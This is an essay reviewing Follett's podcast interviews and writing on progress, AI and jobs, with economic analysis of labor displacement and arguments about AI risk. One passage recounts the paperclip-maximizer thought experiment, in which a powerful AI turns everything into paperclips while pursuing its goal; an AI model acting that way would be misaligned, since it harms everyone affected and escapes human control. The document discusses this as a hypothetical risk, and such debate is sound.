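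Follett argues that progress requires freedom, and that freedom of speech and thought has been rare and usually short-lived. She does not press this view in the book, and told O'Shaughnessy that the epilogue briefly covers several theories of why the Industrial Revolution happened. Pinker credits the Enlightenment, and the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey credits a new respect for commerce. Others point to competition among Europe's many small states, which could not risk suppressing a useful technology as a large empire could. Follett leaves the choice to readers, though she hopes they will settle on freedom. The book's descriptions of lice, famine and rotten teeth cannot help them choose, since all of these theories start from the same miserable past.

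The warning that progress can be lost is harder to assess. Long stagnation before 1750 shows that growth is not automatic, but it is weaker evidence that modern growth is fragile. A medieval city could lose a craft when an army killed the few people who knew it, while today's technical knowledge exists in millions of copies. Individual countries have still lost decades of growth through war or bad government, so Follett is right that nothing guarantees it. But it goes too far to say that everything depends on choices. A city can be conquered, as Baghdad was by the Mongols, and Follett herself told Meany that a city can get the conditions right and still fail through bad luck.

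## The podcast, technology and AI since 2022

*The Human Progress Podcast* is HumanProgress.org's interview show. Human Progress lists Tupy and Follett as its hosts, though by 2026 their colleague Adam Omary also conducted some interviews. Six consecutive episodes from 2023 and 2024 covered science-fiction futures, cryptocurrency, Argentina's president Javier Milei, American energy policy, the history of well-being, and AI at work. Follett seldom argues with her guests on technology, who mostly share the site's optimism. Her questions suggest what interests her, but her guests' answers don't necessarily reflect her views.

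### Will Duffield on uses and dangers

In January 2023, less than two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Follett interviewed Will Duffield, a Cato policy analyst who studies technology. She asked how significant the recent advances were, how they would affect the job market, and what problems they posed. In the Human Progress transcript, Duffield describes language models as systems that find patterns in huge amounts of text and do not reason deductively as people do. He thought finding patterns could still take them past human abilities. For example, one model had learned to tell men's irises from women's with fair accuracy, although nobody knew of any difference between them.

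Duffield was most hopeful about everyday help with tax websites, payroll software and other systems that people find hard to use. He also expected AI to speed up drug discovery by predicting how molecules would combine, so that laboratories would need to make fewer of them. On jobs, he said that the power loom had displaced manual labor, while AI would displace rote office work such as data entry, basic research and legal assistance, along with some creative work. He doubted that artists lost much when people used an app to make a profile picture, because few of those people would have hired an artist. They had used photographs or stock images instead. (Photographers and illustrators earn money from stock images too.)

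When Follett asked about the dangers, Duffield brought up the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone tells a very powerful AI to make paperclips. It builds factories, gathers resources and gradually turns everything into paperclips, without malice, because nobody told it what not to do. Duffield also worried about misuse, because an assistant that helps everyone would help someone who wanted to build a bomb.

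He nevertheless warned against reserving AI for "the vetted or powerful," which he thought would widen gaps in wealth and power and make many kinds of misuse worse. His argument is persuasive for fraud or surveillance, where potential victims can use AI to protect themselves, but less so for weapons that one person could use to kill thousands. If one user in ten million would build such a weapon with an AI's help, giving a billion people access would produce 100 attackers, and everyone else would need a defense ready before they attack.

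### Farms, horses and the lump of labor

Jay Richards, a senior research fellow at the conservative Heritage Foundation, discussed jobs with Follett in an episode released in 2024. Richards speaks of 2022 as the present and Follett mentions ChatGPT, so they probably recorded it in December 2022. Follett said people were more afraid than ever of technological unemployment, the loss of jobs to machines.

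In Human Progress' *Human Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Richards replies that this fear rests on the lump of labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy holds a fixed amount of work, so that a task done by a machine is a job lost for good. Farming is his main example. He says that about 90 percent of Americans lived and worked on farms in 1750, roughly half in 1900, half of that share in 1950, and less than 2 percent in 2022. (The 1950 figure is too high. About 15 percent of Americans lived on farms that year, so the decline was even faster than he says.)

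Other work has grown as machinery has reduced the need for farm workers. In a hypothetical group of 100 workers in 1750, 90 farm and 10 do everything else. Better machinery eventually lets 2 of them grow all the food. If the amount of other work were fixed, 88 people would now have nothing to do, but US unemployment averaged 3.6 percent in 2022.

Richards explains that more efficient work makes goods cheaper, which leaves people with money for other things. If a family earns $100 and its food bill falls from $60 to $15, it has $45 more to spend on shoes, haircuts and medical care, and former farmhands can earn that money by providing them.

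The last step works only if people do the new jobs. Otherwise, they could lose work as horses did. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, even though the amount of hauling grew enormously, because engines did the new work as well as the old. The lump of labor fallacy is a real fallacy, and pointing it out refutes the claim that work will simply run out, but it does not answer the claim that AI will be able to do the new jobs too.

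Richards said the idea of machines replacing people assumes the two are relevantly alike, and he rejected it because machines have no will, self-consciousness or first-person perspective. He called the term artificial intelligence "almost all marketing hype." But an employer who needs a contract checked pays for a correct contract, which a system can supply without having an inner life. Richards himself predicted that machines would take over low-level writing and some of the work of coders, neither of which requires consciousness.

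A better reply comes from the theory of comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of computing can produce 100 reports or 10 lessons, and an hour of a person's time can produce one of either. The AI gives up ten reports for each lesson it teaches, while the person gives up only one. As long as computing is scarce, it makes sense to leave some teaching to people, even though the AI is better at both jobs. This keeps people employed, but it doesn't guarantee them a decent wage. If an hour of computing costs $20, an AI lesson costs $2, and a person can't charge more than that unless students prefer a human teacher. Some students would, just as Richards said some buyers want handmade shoes. Falling prices would also let $2 buy more, although rents might not fall.

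Richards was more worried about the speed of change. An industry that employs hundreds of thousands of people can disappear quickly, he said, and telling someone who can't pay the mortgage that there will be more jobs in two years "still doesn't solve the problem." The wait can be much longer, as it was in early industrial Britain, where wages barely rose for two generations. He advised people to learn to read, write and reason well, and to add technical skills on the side.

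He opposed a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, partly because he thought it would pay people not to work. However, people keep a basic income when they take a job, so it doesn't penalize work as some welfare benefits do. It may still lead people to work slightly less. In an American experiment reported in 2024, Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave low-income people $1,000 a month for three years, and the recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group.

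### The jobs figures in late 2026

Four years later, Richards's forecast has held up. US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above trend.

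The layoff count could be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because it leaves out companies that quietly stop hiring junior staff.

Call centers are a less encouraging case. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs put employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. HumanProgress.org wrote in its introduction to the Richards episode that the new jobs created by technology had so far been of higher quality, which was not true for these workers, at least.

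The economist Daniel Susskind (2025) said in a lecture that fears about the number of jobs looked misplaced so far, but that new technologies seemed to be changing the nature of jobs. Bateman and Merchant (2026) discuss a harsher version of this idea in *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*. Brian Merchant, a journalist who has interviewed hundreds of workers affected by AI, believes employers use the technology as leverage to make work less skilled and less secure. Both views are compatible with low unemployment.

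It is also weak evidence about future systems. McDowell (2026) describes scenarios from the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones. In one, AI is another general-purpose technology that delivers steady growth, and in another it transforms the whole economy. The farm example is a good guide to the first. The 2026 figures fit the first too, but they are also about what one would expect in the early years of the second, before AI could do most jobs.

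### Fear of change

Follett discussed attitudes to risk more generally with Gena Gorlin, a clinical psychologist who had written an essay called "Death Is the Default." In the Human Progress transcript, Gorlin argued that doing nothing leads to hunger, disease and disorder, so avoiding new things is not safe. She said people prefer what they already have and would often turn down a better house to avoid moving. Follett agreed that progress has to overcome human irrationality and bias as well as nature. While summarizing Gorlin's essay and asking what it meant, Follett called building "still safer" than not building.

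Gorlin's argument is strongest where doing nothing causes visible harm. A country that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal, which kills people through air pollution. The argument is harder to apply to a technology that might cause irreversible harm, because not building a more powerful AI next year would leave the world roughly as it is now, with its remaining diseases and poverty lasting somewhat longer. How much harm that delay would cause, and how much danger it would avoid, depends on the technology.

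James Pethokoukis, a senior fellow at the conservative think tank American Enterprise Institute, came on the podcast in 2023 to discuss his book *The Conservative Futurist*. Follett asked how science fiction had gone from optimism to the bleak television series *Black Mirror*. Pethokoukis blamed a slowdown that began in the early 1970s, when the great industrial inventions had delivered most of their productivity gains. He said the United States then made the slowdown worse by cutting back on basic science and regulating too heavily.

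In the Human Progress interview, Follett also asked Pethokoukis to identify "today's enemies of progress." He named people whose first response to advances in AI is that it will kill us or take our jobs. This test depends on people's conclusions, so careful and careless researchers alike would fail it. Follett's best question came later, when she asked what he would tell someone who feared losing a career or seeing a hometown's economy collapse. He said that people need to believe they can adapt, with training programs to help them, and admitted that some might end up worse off.

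In May 2026, Jim O'Shaughnessy asked Follett what the biggest obstacle to progress was. "I think right now the big battle is probably fear of AI," she said. She acknowledged that someone usually loses from an innovation even when most people gain. But she saw opposition to AI as part of an old pattern in which people are biased against change and established businesses fight whatever threatens them. Taxi companies had used regulation against Uber and Lyft, she said, and now the ride-hailing companies were trying to block self-driving cars such as Waymo's.

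The general point has good support. In Chicago Booth's *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that progress can reverse when entrenched institutions block new ideas. The Waymo example is weaker, because Uber has offered Waymo rides through its own app since 2023, and much of the resistance to driverless vehicles has come from labor unions. Follett is probably right about safety. Waymo's published data show that its vehicles have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, although the evidence on deaths is thinner because they are rare.

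Self-interest and dislike of change don't explain the warnings from AI companies. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, and warned that the people building advanced AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed with the warning and personally put the risk above 10 percent. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) A large AI company might gain from rules that burden smaller rivals, but a researcher who resigns gives up a share of any such gain. These people could still be wrong, but showing that requires an argument about AI.

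### What Follett has written herself

Follett's most direct article on the subject is *How Robot Housekeepers Could Spark a New Baby Boom*, which she published in the Deseret News in November 2025 and then on Human Progress. Social media users had mocked NEO, a household robot that struggled to close a dishwasher and needed a remote human operator for many chores. Follett calls herself a techno-optimist in the article and argues that such machines could make it easier to raise children. She cites a theory that refrigerators, washing machines and other appliances helped cause the baby boom of the 1950s.

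Economists have tested this theory and found evidence against it. In 2011 Martha Bailey and William Collins found that American counties where appliances spread faster did not have larger increases in births. The Amish, who use few modern appliances, also had a baby boom. Follett does write that the causes are disputed, that robots would not guarantee more births, and that the record of population forecasts is a reason for humility.

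In *Evolving Markets Drove the Remote Work Revolution*, a Past Imperfect post that does not mention AI, Follett reports that 78 percent of full-time American employees who could work remotely did so at least part of the time in 2025. She attributes this to free choices by employers and workers, and opposes a plan by the Australian state of Victoria to make working from home a legal right. The figures are good evidence that people like the arrangement, though the shift began during a pandemic in which many governments ordered people to stay at home. Remote work also makes markets easy to defend because employers and workers often both gain from it, whereas a company that replaces an employee with software can gain while the employee loses.

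Most of her other writing is about the past. In *Welcome to Past Imperfect*, Follett (2025) said her newsletter would focus primarily on history, and that winter she posted about scarlet fever, Charles Dickens and the dangers of horse-drawn sleighs. In 2026 she wrote about preindustrial marriage in *Happily Never After*, and argued in another piece that smartphones did not start the decline in dating and fertility but may help reverse it.

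The public record examined contains no signed argument by Follett on AI extinction risk, alignment or AI regulation. She did discuss AI policy in episode 87, from fall 2026, when she and Kristian Stout, a technology policy scholar, talked about what holds back AI innovation and why slowing it could be harmful.

Other people have written about AI for her website and for Cato. Human Progress published Joakim Book's *AI, Tractors, and the Slow Diffusion of Labor-Saving Devices* in February 2024. In June 2026 the site ran *The AI Debate: Extinction Versus Salvation* by Saul Zimet and *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?* by Adam Omary and Jennifer Huddleston. In *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, on Cato's blog, Huddleston (2026) argued for solutions that balance the risks without shutting down innovation. Two months later, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*,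 Londono (2026) called for light-touch regulation. Follett may well agree with these colleagues, but she did not co-write any of these pieces.

### Past panics as evidence

Follett describes opposition to AI as an old pattern, which is a common argument. Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old news clippings, has documented many technology panics, in which public alarm about a new technology later looks exaggerated. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has praised its material on electricity, bicycles, elevators and radio, and wondered whether warnings of extinction from AI would one day join the collection. Richards gave Follett the example of a 1960s letter warning President Lyndon Johnson that machines would take all the work. US unemployment was about 5 percent in 1964 and 3.5 percent in 1969.

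The history shows that alarm about new technology is often wrong, as are claims that a new machine is different from all earlier ones. That is a good reason to ask for evidence before restricting a technology. It is less clear how much the history should reassure anyone, because an archive of panics leaves out the warnings that proved right. Public health experts warned in 1925 that lead in gasoline would poison people, and the United States took about seventy years to remove it from ordinary fuel. Pethokoukis himself praised the kind of environmentalism behind its removal. Some other predictions failed because people acted on them. Governments restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer began to recover.

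Extinction is a special case, because if any past prediction of it had come true, no one would be here to count the failures. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weak evidence about a new danger. AI also differs from bicycles and radio, since earlier machines replaced muscle or particular mental tasks and left general reasoning to people. An essay in Psychiatric Times (2025) called the human past "an untrustworthy prologue" to AI's future for much the same reason.

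Optimists can reply that AI's abilities will also help people find and fix its faults, and that new technology usually becomes safer with use. O'Shaughnessy made this argument to Follett about fire, which people controlled with alarms, extinguishers and fire departments instead of banning it. The argument is reasonable for accidents that people survive and learn from. But cities burned many times before they had good fire departments, and people could not learn in this way from an accident that nobody survived.

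Follett was fairer to past pessimists than her argument required. She told O'Shaughnessy that fear of overpopulation was somewhat understandable in the 1960s and 1970s, because the world's population was growing at an unprecedented rate. She then explained that the predicted famines did not happen because birth rates fell as more children survived, and new farming methods greatly increased harvests. This explanation is much stronger than pointing out that earlier predictions were wrong, because it identifies what prevented the disaster. A comparable case against an AI catastrophe would have to explain what will keep very capable systems under human control, which the history of bicycles and radio can't explain.
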